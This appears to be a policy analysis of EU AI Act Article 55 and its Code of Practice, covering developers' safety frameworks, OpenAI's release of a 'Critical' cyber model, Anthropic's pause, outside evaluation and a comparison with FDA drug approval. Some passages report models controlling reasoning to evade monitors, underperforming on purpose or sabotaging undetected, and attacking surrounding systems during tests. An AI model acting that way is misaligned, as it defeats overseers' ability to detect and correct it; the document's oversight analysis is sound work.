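The argument starts from *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment about powers that a European authority had handed to private bodies. The Court of Justice allowed the delegation of clearly defined powers that judges can review against objective criteria, but not of wide discretion to balance competing goals. Later cases on what legislators may leave to the Commission follow similar reasoning. In one, the Court held that rules letting border guards stop ships and detain people at sea interfered so seriously with fundamental rights that the legislature had to be involved.

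*Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (Palumbo, 2025) then applies these limits to systemic risk. After listing the choices reserved for legislators, Palumbo writes, "This is all that systemic risk management seems to be about." Both the DSA and the AI Act protect interests such as public health, public security and "society as a whole" without defining them. In practice the companies decide, under the Commission's supervision, what these words cover, how to measure the danger and what to sacrifice to reduce it.

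Palumbo rejects the objection that legislators made the choice themselves when they imposed the duty and told companies, in the DSA, to act reasonably and proportionately. Palumbo argues that these words are too vague to guide anyone. One company could remove false political claims, another could label them and a third could leave them alone, and each could call its choice proportionate.

A better reply for AI models is that a company deciding how safe its own product must be isn't obviously using public power. The law constantly requires private firms to judge what is reasonable, and courts correct them afterwards. Palumbo's argument is stronger for platforms, which restrict what other people may publish, and Palumbo accepts that the problem is more evident there. But a chatbot that millions of people use to find information can also affect what they learn, so the difference between platforms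 and AI models may shrink.

The strength of the objection also depends on the danger. Hardly anyone disputes that helping someone build a biological weapon is bad, although people may disagree about how much useful biology a model should refuse to discuss to prevent that. "Harmful manipulation" is more contested, because some people see manipulation where others see political persuasion. The EU's courts have never ruled on political discretion in this kind of regulation, and Palumbo doesn't propose abandoning it.

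If Palumbo is right, giving the AI Office a veto over releases would not solve the problem, because the Commission isn't the legislature either. An official applying an undefined standard of acceptable risk would be making the same political choice. Legislators would have to set the main limits themselves. Benifei and his colleagues relied on the same border-guard judgment to argue that a code of practice can't rewrite the Act's essential rules.

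### Too heavy, too vague, or both?

Many companies make the opposite complaint. In July 2025, the heads of nearly 50 large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* quotes their warning that "unclear, overlapping" rules could threaten Europe's competitiveness. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU rules for general purpose AI model developers are ready*, opposed the delay and described the request as part of a wider pressure campaign that included American technology companies and the Trump administration.

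In the 2026 amendments, legislators postponed the high-risk rules but left Article 55 in force, which gave the companies roughly half of what they wanted. The pressure to simplify has continued. In October 2026, 59 European scientists and business leaders urged governments, in The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), to stop "burying our innovators in bureaucracy". Their letter covers the EU's whole digital rulebook, so it is weak evidence about Article 55.

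A more specific objection is that the Code of Practice goes beyond the Act. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, said this of the final version and called it overly prescriptive, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Some lawyers raised similar worries about the drafts, for example in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). The objection has some merit, because Article 55 doesn't mention risk tiers, external evaluators or a 20-day testing period, and legislators never voted on them. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but it remains a benchmark for those that refuse.

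Others find the rules too vague. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the Code gives too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working risk management system. Benifei and his colleagues also complained of legal uncertainty, although they wanted the Code to be stricter.

The Code can be both too detailed and too vague, because it sets out procedures in detail without clearly defining the result they should achieve. A company can follow every step, pay outside testers, file a long report and still not know whether the AI Office will accept its judgment of what risk is acceptable. This uncertainty burdens careful companies but may benefit careless ones, since officials can't point to a limit those companies have crossed. An official limit for even one of the four listed risks would make the law more predictable for companies, and they would no longer decide for themselves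 how much of that risk is acceptable.

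## What do providers' tests and release decisions show so far?

The leading developers sometimes hold models back when they judge the risk too high, and they publish much about their models' dangers that Article 55 doesn't require them to publish. They have also rewritten their own stopping rules as their models came close to triggering them. In the two most informative cases of 2026, OpenAI released a model that it rated "Critical" for cyberattacks, and Anthropic paused the general release of its new models. Each company made its own decision, and Article 55 had no visible effect on either decision.

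### How closely do published frameworks follow the Code?

The Code of Practice requires signatories to examine four risks and set measurable tiers for them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's public rulebook for dangerous capabilities, came out three months before the final Code and covers the four risks unevenly.

| Risk every signatory must examine | Treatment in OpenAI's 2025 framework |
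|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Two danger thresholds for biology and chemistry; none for nuclear and radiological help, which OpenAI only studies |
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Two danger thresholds |
| Loss of human control | Two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research; none for models that copy themselves, resist shutdown or undermine their safeguards |
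| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework; OpenAI relies on usage rules and monitoring |

An earlier version of OpenAI's safety framework covered persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Act defines systemic risk much more widely, to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A company could therefore follow OpenAI's public framework fully and still fall short of the Code. OpenAI may still have kept its promise, because the Framework that a signatory gives the AI Office may contain more than the one on its website.

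By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, two months after the Code had made manipulation one of the four required risks. The timing is consistent with the Code having influenced the decision, but doesn't prove that it did.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. None scored above a C+, and the institute found that company practice still fell short of emerging standards, including the Code.

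Writing a measurable risk tier is not especially hard. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, drawn mainly from the Code. Its cyberattack tier begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a company would have to protect the weights against theft by most malicious attackers. Before release, it would also have to check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards may not be enough for them. A developer that copies the template therefore still has to work out whether the tier's threshold is set at the right level.

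### Have companies moved their own stopping points?

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Some definitions include numbers. For example, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it produces a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

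The definition for cyberattacks is looser. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Somebody has to judge what counts as "many" and "hardened". OpenAI sets indicative scores for its automated tests in advance, but an internal Safety Advisory Group judges from all the evidence whether a model meets the definition. The group then recommends whether to release the model, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

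OpenAI can release a model that reaches either threshold if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

In its first framework, a trial version from December 2023, OpenAI promised to release only models whose risk scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and to develop further only those that scored "high" or lower. The April 2025 version no longer sets a specific limit on the risk that remains after safeguards. The change is smaller than it looks, since both versions allow OpenAI to release a dangerous model if its safeguards work well enough. By June 2025, the company was preparing for models close to its High threshold in biology.

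The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Article 55 has no provision about competitors, though a company could cite them when arguing about proportionality.

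Anthropic has also loosened its safety rules. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it no longer covered theft by some kinds of insider, about a week before releasing the first model to which it applied that standard. In February 2026, as *TIME* reported, it dropped the policy's central promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

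Companies can have good reasons to revise their frameworks. They wrote the first versions before anyone had a model near the thresholds, and some of those early guesses were bound to be wrong. But if a company rewrites a rule when it already has a model at a threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or found the rule inconvenient. A revision made well before the test results come in deserves more trust.

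In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could no longer rule out that an upcoming model called Astra had reached Critical. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document, most of which dated back to 2023.

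### OpenAI rates a model "Critical" and releases it

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that is Critical in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI slowed development considerably but did not stop all of it. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models. It held its largest planned run for longer and continued with smaller ones. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and estimated that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

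Whether this was the required halt depends on whether the new controls count as the missing standard. OpenAI wrote both the rule and the controls, and it also decided whether the controls counted. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. The post also said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

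That was 19 working days after OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out the Critical rating. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for evaluation alone in most cases, although OpenAI had started testing Astra before its August announcement.

The evidence for the safeguards is more mixed than the evidence for the rating. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on further filters and account monitoring to catch the rest. OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol did so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, and Astra never did.

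However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI pointed out that it had mostly seen this when Astra was instructed to do it, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. That is a reasonable argument for releasing Astra, but the framework doesn't specify how much harder to monitor a model would have to become before OpenAI would withhold it.

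OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the strongest hacking abilities and planned to include more defenders later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

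### What did the British test add?

The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest, but objects that "'Critical' is OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provided a partial outside check on 1 December 2026. It published results for GPT-6 Astra and for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had introduced in November, and said the results supported the Critical rating for both.

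AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, which used a simulated company network. AISI built the network with strong security controls and no planted way in, so a model had to find its own route. Both Astra models broke in without human help in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. Its median cost per run was $168. No model had completed even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

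The task was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Still, Sol failed every time on the same range, so the jump in ability between the models is hard to dispute.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the results don't show how the models behave in public use. OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on two findings, that the model was extremely capable and that its safeguards were good enough. AISI's results support the finding about capability, which OpenAI had already conceded, but they don't test the finding about safeguards, which allowed OpenAI to sell the model. The results came out almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

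OpenAI regulated itself better than a cynic would have predicted. It gave its model the worst available rating although a milder one would have been more convenient, accepted delays, and published results that critics could use against it. It also decided when to end its own halt and what "sufficiently" meant, and no one could overrule it before release.

None of OpenAI's four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September mentions the Act, although the AI Office had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, five days before the first announcement. OpenAI attributed the delays to the Hugging Face break-in and to its own threshold. This omission is only weak evidence that the law had no influence, since OpenAI has signed the Code and had duties to assess Astra and report on it before any release in the EU. The company would probably have done much of the same work without those duties,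 because its own framework called for it.

### Anthropic holds back its new models

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

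Anthropic's pause on releases is what Measure 4.2 of the Code requires of a signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable. It is also good evidence that a company can hold back releases when money is at stake. But Anthropic will decide when the filters have improved enough, and it can lift the pause without anyone's approval. Resuming without an explanation would at least be embarrassing, because the company announced the pause publicly.

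A pause by one company may not achieve much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, presumably because other developers would carry on. A legal duty binds competitors too, so a company doesn't lose customers to them by being careful. Article 55 could work this way, but only if the AI Office expected the same caution from every provider.

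Earlier that month, METR had shown how much an outside evaluator can add when it has access to internal data. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The public can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

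The AI Act may have added some pressure, since the Commission sent Anthropic further questions about the break-ins that same month. But the AI Office had not ordered any safeguard, and the training delay concerns a model that Anthropic hasn't trained yet. The Office's power to act is most disputed for such models.

### How much do outside testers get to see?

Evaluators' access to models varies widely. One may get a few days with a nearly finished model, while another may also get the version without safeguards, the internal logs and conversations with the people who built it. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss or exaggerate a danger, but it also gives more people the chance to leak secrets. The Code requires adequate access but leaves unclear what counts as adequate in practice.

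In April 2025, shortly before the Code was published, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. In the framework it published that month, OpenAI promises independent evaluation only if it considers deeper testing warranted, and then only "when available and feasible". Under the Code, external testing is the default, and a company has to justify any exception.

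*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside AI security firm Irregular, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" class. A company with stricter criteria might have reserved its highest rating for a model that could solve Elite challenges, so the developer still chooses the threshold even when outside measurements are good.

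In November 2026 OpenAI began to offer outside assessors much deeper access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI announced the arrangement more than ten weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, so it provides no evidence about that model, though it is promising for later ones.

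Public documents don't reliably show how often outside evaluators had serious access to a model before its release, since companies announce outside tests one model at a time and describe the access in their own terms. The AI Office is better placed to find out, because signatories have to give it their external evaluators' reports or explain why there aren't any.

The AI Office has started to define who counts as a proper evaluator. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the subject, and 19 organisations took part on 15 July. The Office presented a system for scoring evaluators on the qualifications and independence that the Code requires. The Commission published a report on the workshop in October and described it as the Office's current view, which may change as the field develops.

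At present, a company picks its own evaluator and argues that the choice was sound. The scoring system could be important because official scores would let the AI Office object to an evaluator that is weak or not independent, without first proving that the evaluator's conclusions were wrong.

Another workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November defines this as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office wants advice on whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that the company uses only internally. It also asks how long evaluators should stay, who could grade them, what they may publish, and on what grounds a company may delay or redact their findings, which is already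 a practical question given Anthropic's redactions.

These are still questions, and the AI Office hasn't proposed to make embedded evaluation compulsory. It may not need a new law to push providers towards it, because Article 55 already requires them to evaluate models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". If several leading developers voluntarily let evaluators in and the Office comes to treat that as the state of the art, a company that refuses will have to justify its refusal.

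California, like Europe, has too few people able to check companies' self-assessments, which limits how far those assessments can be trusted. Its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach but concludes that California will need to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

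### What stays in the Model Reports?

Outsiders can read the companies' public frameworks, blog posts and system cards (the safety documents that developers publish with new models), as well as whatever AISI, METR and firms such as Irregular are allowed to publish. These sources contain a lot of information about what the models can do but much less about why a company found the remaining risk acceptable.

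Under the Code, that reasoning belongs in the Model Report, which the AI Office receives in confidence. If OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the EU on 3 September and used the longest extension that the Code allows, its full report was due by 24 September. Neither the report nor any reply from the Office is public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials found the reasoning convincing, pressed OpenAI for stronger filters and got them, or never read the report.

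The public record isn't enough to tell whether Article 55 has made any release safer. It contains no case of a provider withholding or restricting a model at the AI Office's request, but safety improvements agreed privately in a compliance dialogue wouldn't appear in it. The Office could probably reduce this uncertainty without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many Model Reports it has received, how many included an external evaluation, how many companies relied on an exception, and how many releases changed after it asked questions.

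## How does medicine approval work, and does the comparison hold?

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as dangerous, decided that its own safeguards were good enough, and released it. A drug company could not do this with a medicine, because a public authority would have to approve the sale first. People who want AI models to need approval before release often point to medicine for that reason. The comparison holds on who makes the decision, but less well on the evidence used to make it. A medicines regulator judges a fixed substance, meant for a stated use, on trials that measure what happens to patients. Nobody yet has an equivalent trial for a general-purpose model.

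### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Most candidate drugs fail long before any regulator considers whether they can be sold. Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014) estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 compounds drop out for every drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves.

A company starts with laboratory and animal tests. Before it gives the drug to people, it must send the FDA the results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the study. It also needs written approval from an ethics board. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, the company may begin the study if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days. The FDA can impose a "clinical hold", for instance if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, but the FDA's *Step 3* describes such holds as rare.

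Human trials then run in three phases. Phase 1 tests the drug in 20 to 100 people for several months to find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and can take two years. Phase 3 tests whether the drug helps, in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and produces most of the safety data. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25–30% from phase 3. Ken Getz of Tufts University told CenterWatch that most drugs spend five to seven years in these phases.

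The company then files everything it has, including unfavourable results. FDA's *Step 4* explains that specialists review each part of the file over 6 to 10 months, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld data. A senior official decides, and the company can appeal. The law requires "substantial evidence", which the FDA normally takes to mean two well-controlled phase 3 trials. The official must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks for the proposed use, so the FDA can approve a highly toxic cancer drug but would refuse an equally toxic headache pill.

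In the EU, national authorities authorise the trials, but a company can get permission to sell a medicine in every member state through one central procedure. This procedure is compulsory for most new cancer, diabetes and biotechnology medicines. Under the EU's 2004 medicines regulation, a scientific committee at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has up to 210 days to assess the file, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The European Commission then has 67 days to decide. Including the time for answers, the procedure usually takes more than a year.

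| | Human trials in the US | Sale in the US | Sale in the EU (central procedure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The FDA, alongside an ethics board | The FDA | The Commission, on the EMA's advice |
| Against what line? | No unreasonable risk to volunteers | Substantial evidence that the drug works, and benefits that outweigh the risks | Proven quality, safety and efficacy, and a favourable balance of benefit and risk |
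| At what moment? | Before the first volunteer takes the drug | Before sale | Before sale |
| What if the authority is silent? | The trial may start after 30 days | No sale | No sale |

The FDA approves most of the applications it receives. A 2021 analysis by BIO, the American biotechnology industry association, found that drug programmes entering phase 1 between 2011 and 2020 had a 7.9% chance of approval, rising to about 90% once the company had applied. The FDA therefore exerts most of its influence before companies apply. They know what evidence it will demand, so they run expensive trials and abandon drugs that would fail. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, makes this argument in his history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010).

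Oversight continues after approval. The FDA collects reports of side effects and can demand further studies, restrict distribution or change the label. It needs these powers because trials miss some risks. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans had taken it by 2004, when a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Its maker, Merck, then withdrew the drug.

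### What changed in 1962

In 1938, after a mass poisoning, the United States began requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The year before, the S.E. Massengill Company had sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug that contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The company had tested the product's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was toxic. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models, recounts that more than 100 people died while nearly all the FDA's inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining bottles.

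Under that first system, the FDA had 60 days to refuse a drug, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market from 1960 by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. It also harmed some in the United States, where *Certified Safe* counts 17 abnormal births. Human trials didn't need the FDA's permission at the time, and the company that wanted to sell thalidomide there had already given it to doctors as an experimental drug. About 20,000 Americans took it.

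Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, although the problem with thalidomide had been safety. The FDA had to approve each drug explicitly, so a drug could no longer be sold just because the agency had not objected. The FDA also gained control over human trials. The reform changed three of the four answers in the table.

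The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attack on the reform in 1973, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. The number of new drugs per year had fallen from about 40 before 1962 to about 16 afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier pattern to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the reform, and used what doctors went on prescribing to estimate what those drugs would have been worth. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equal to a 5–10% tax on all their drug purchases.

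Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that many of the missing ones might have added little to existing treatments. The fall was also partly international. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas published a comparison of the United States and Britain. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had dropped about sixfold in the United States over the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which didn't then require proof that a drug worked. They estimated that American regulation had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, which is a large effect but much smaller than the full sixfold drop.

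Peltzman's estimate of the benefits looks less secure, because it assumes that doctors soon learn from experience which drugs work. The 1962 law also made the FDA re-examine drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone, and by 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years. If doctors had learned to avoid ineffective drugs as quickly as Peltzman assumed, the FDA should have found far fewer.

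Much of the harm from requiring approval also came from slow decisions rather than from the demand for evidence. Pharmacy Times (2025) reports that the FDA took 21 to 29 months on average to decide before a 1992 law let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. The FDA's target for a standard review is now about ten months. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost them at most 56,000 through drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. However, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in the same year that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

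An approval authority for AI would need enough staff to avoid the delays of the 1980s. It would also face the same pressure toward caution as the FDA, because the victims of a dangerous model it approved would be visible and angry, while hardly anyone would know what they had missed if it held up a useful one.

### Hinton's proposal

In a podcast of 6 October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for an AI approval system modelled on the FDA's. Shibu (2026) covered the proposal for American business readers in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. Hinton had addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September (KUAR, *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed*, 2026), and he told the podcast's host that the idea of making companies prove safety first had come up there.

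According to 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that drug companies spend roughly a billion dollars convincing the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least the same requirement. The figure is about right, but most of the money pays for trials, including trials of drugs that fail. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated in 2016 that companies spend $1.4 billion for each drug that wins approval, before counting the cost of capital. An AI company could spend as much on testing and still not have results a regulator could rely on.

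虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that Hinton compares regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake, and that he thinks governments may have only a year or two to prepare. His main concern is the burden of proof. Companies now release a model and society finds out what is wrong with it, but he proposes that they show why it is safe enough before releasing it. OpenAI had by then shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests raised doubts about whether it would obey users and stay within its permissions. That was a cautious decision, but OpenAI was free to release the model.

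Hinton's proposal didn't specify which models would need approval, what evidence would be enough, whether each update would need a fresh decision, or who should decide. A week later, he and Yoshua Bengio joined some 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). But the FDA's power comes from its control over a large national market, and an international body would have no such control unless governments gave it some.

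### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts

Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell tested the analogy in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends, at least partly, on a required minimum of experiments. The required experiments limit officials' discretion over the licence. A law that required the experiments but no licence would resemble Article 55. They conclude, for four reasons, that simply copying the FDA would work badly for the most advanced AI models.

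First, the regulated product is hard to define. A company may offer the same AI model with and without internet access, with different safeguards, or in a version that a customer has trained further. An authority has to decide which of these counts as the product it approved.

They also argue that AI involves what economists call Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities of the outcomes. A drug trial estimates how often a known kind of harm occurs, but a regulator that can't list the possible harms doesn't know which experiments to require, and passing the wrong ones would be little evidence of safety.

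Their third difficulty is that AI's risks may be transmissible, spreading beyond the user. The fourth is that no single applicant controls everything that determines whether an AI product is safe, because one company trains the model, another adapts it, a third hosts it and a fourth sells the app. A drug company, by contrast, is responsible for its drug from the first trial to the label.

Approval regulation should therefore work best for a product with clear boundaries and a single responsible company, whose main harms show up in experiments and affect only its users. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule it out for AI. They expect governments to overcome some of these problems by learning from lighter regulation and better tests. On this view, Article 55 could be a useful step toward prior approval, because the AI Office can use the Model Reports it collects to learn which tests predict trouble.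 It will learn much less if it doesn't compare the reports with what happens after release.

*Certified Safe* is more hopeful. It notes that companies develop advanced models in a fairly standard sequence and that there are few such models to review. It borrows mainly from aircraft certification, in which the regulator and the manufacturer agree on a list of requirements for each new design. That would partly answer the objection about uncertainty, since the authority wouldn't need one test for all models, but someone would still have to write a list that covered the real dangers.

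### A stated use and a fixed product

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, while a general-purpose model has none. This difference is less sharp in practice because doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. American doctors may legally do this, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, although companies may not promote those uses. Radley and colleagues found in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses, and that most of these had little or no scientific support.

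Medicine copes with this partly because a doctor stands between the drug and the patient. Most people who use a chatbot have no such intermediary, but a company can add a similar check by offering a model's most dangerous abilities only to vetted customers, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest hacking abilities. An authority could approve a model for general release with those abilities blocked and require a separate approval to offer them more widely. This wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

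Updates are a bigger problem. A drug molecule stays the same for decades, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Under the FDA's standard ten-month review, the first model would have waited until the following July, long after its successor was ready. Exempting updates would not solve this, because a small change in training can remove a safeguard or add an ability.

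The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices that contain AI, such as software that reads scans. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This works for software that reads scans because the manufacturer can measure its error rate after each update. A plan for a general-purpose model would have to rely on the same tests that are in doubt for the original approval.

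### Rare disasters and other people's risks

Drug trials measure outcomes that matter in themselves, such as whether patients survive. Tests of AI models mostly measure stand-ins, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request, and how well these predict real harm is disputed.

Even so, drug trials are poor at finding rare harms. If a side effect affects 1 person in 10,000, a phase 3 trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of including at least one case. Regulators accept this because rare side effects appear one patient at a time, so monitoring can detect them while the drug has still harmed few people compared with the number it helps. A model that helped someone start an epidemic might do most of its damage in a single event. Monitoring after release would then help less, and safety would depend more on the check before release, although that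 check is less reliable than a drug trial. For frequent harms, such as fraud or harmful advice, the medical combination of a check before release and monitoring afterwards fits much better.

A patient who takes a risky drug usually hopes to benefit from it and has a doctor to explain the danger. When criminals use an AI model to attack a computer network, the network's owner gets no benefit and never agreed to the risk. The case for a public decision is therefore stronger than it is for most medicines, but the decision is also harder because officials would have to weigh one group's benefits against another group's losses.

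In 2017 the FDA asked the maker of Opana ER, an opioid painkiller, to withdraw the drug because people were crushing and injecting it, which had contributed to an outbreak of HIV. The drug worked for patients who took it as prescribed. The FDA weighed the harm from misuse against those benefits, but only after the drug had been on sale for years. A regulator could treat the misuse of AI models in the same way, but it would need evidence of their benefits to decide how much risk is worth accepting. Hinton's proposal concerns only proof of safety.

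### Risks before sale

The analogy with medicine is more useful for dangers that arise during development than its critics tend to acknowledge. A check at the point of sale would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, but medicine also has a check before testing, which Congress added after doctors had handed out thalidomide as an experimental drug. According to 虎嗅网, Hinton told the podcast that a model is harmless as a file and becomes dangerous once a company runs it, even if only to test it. A full copy of the medical system would therefore require a company to get permission before running its riskiest models, and would set conditions on how it must isolate them.

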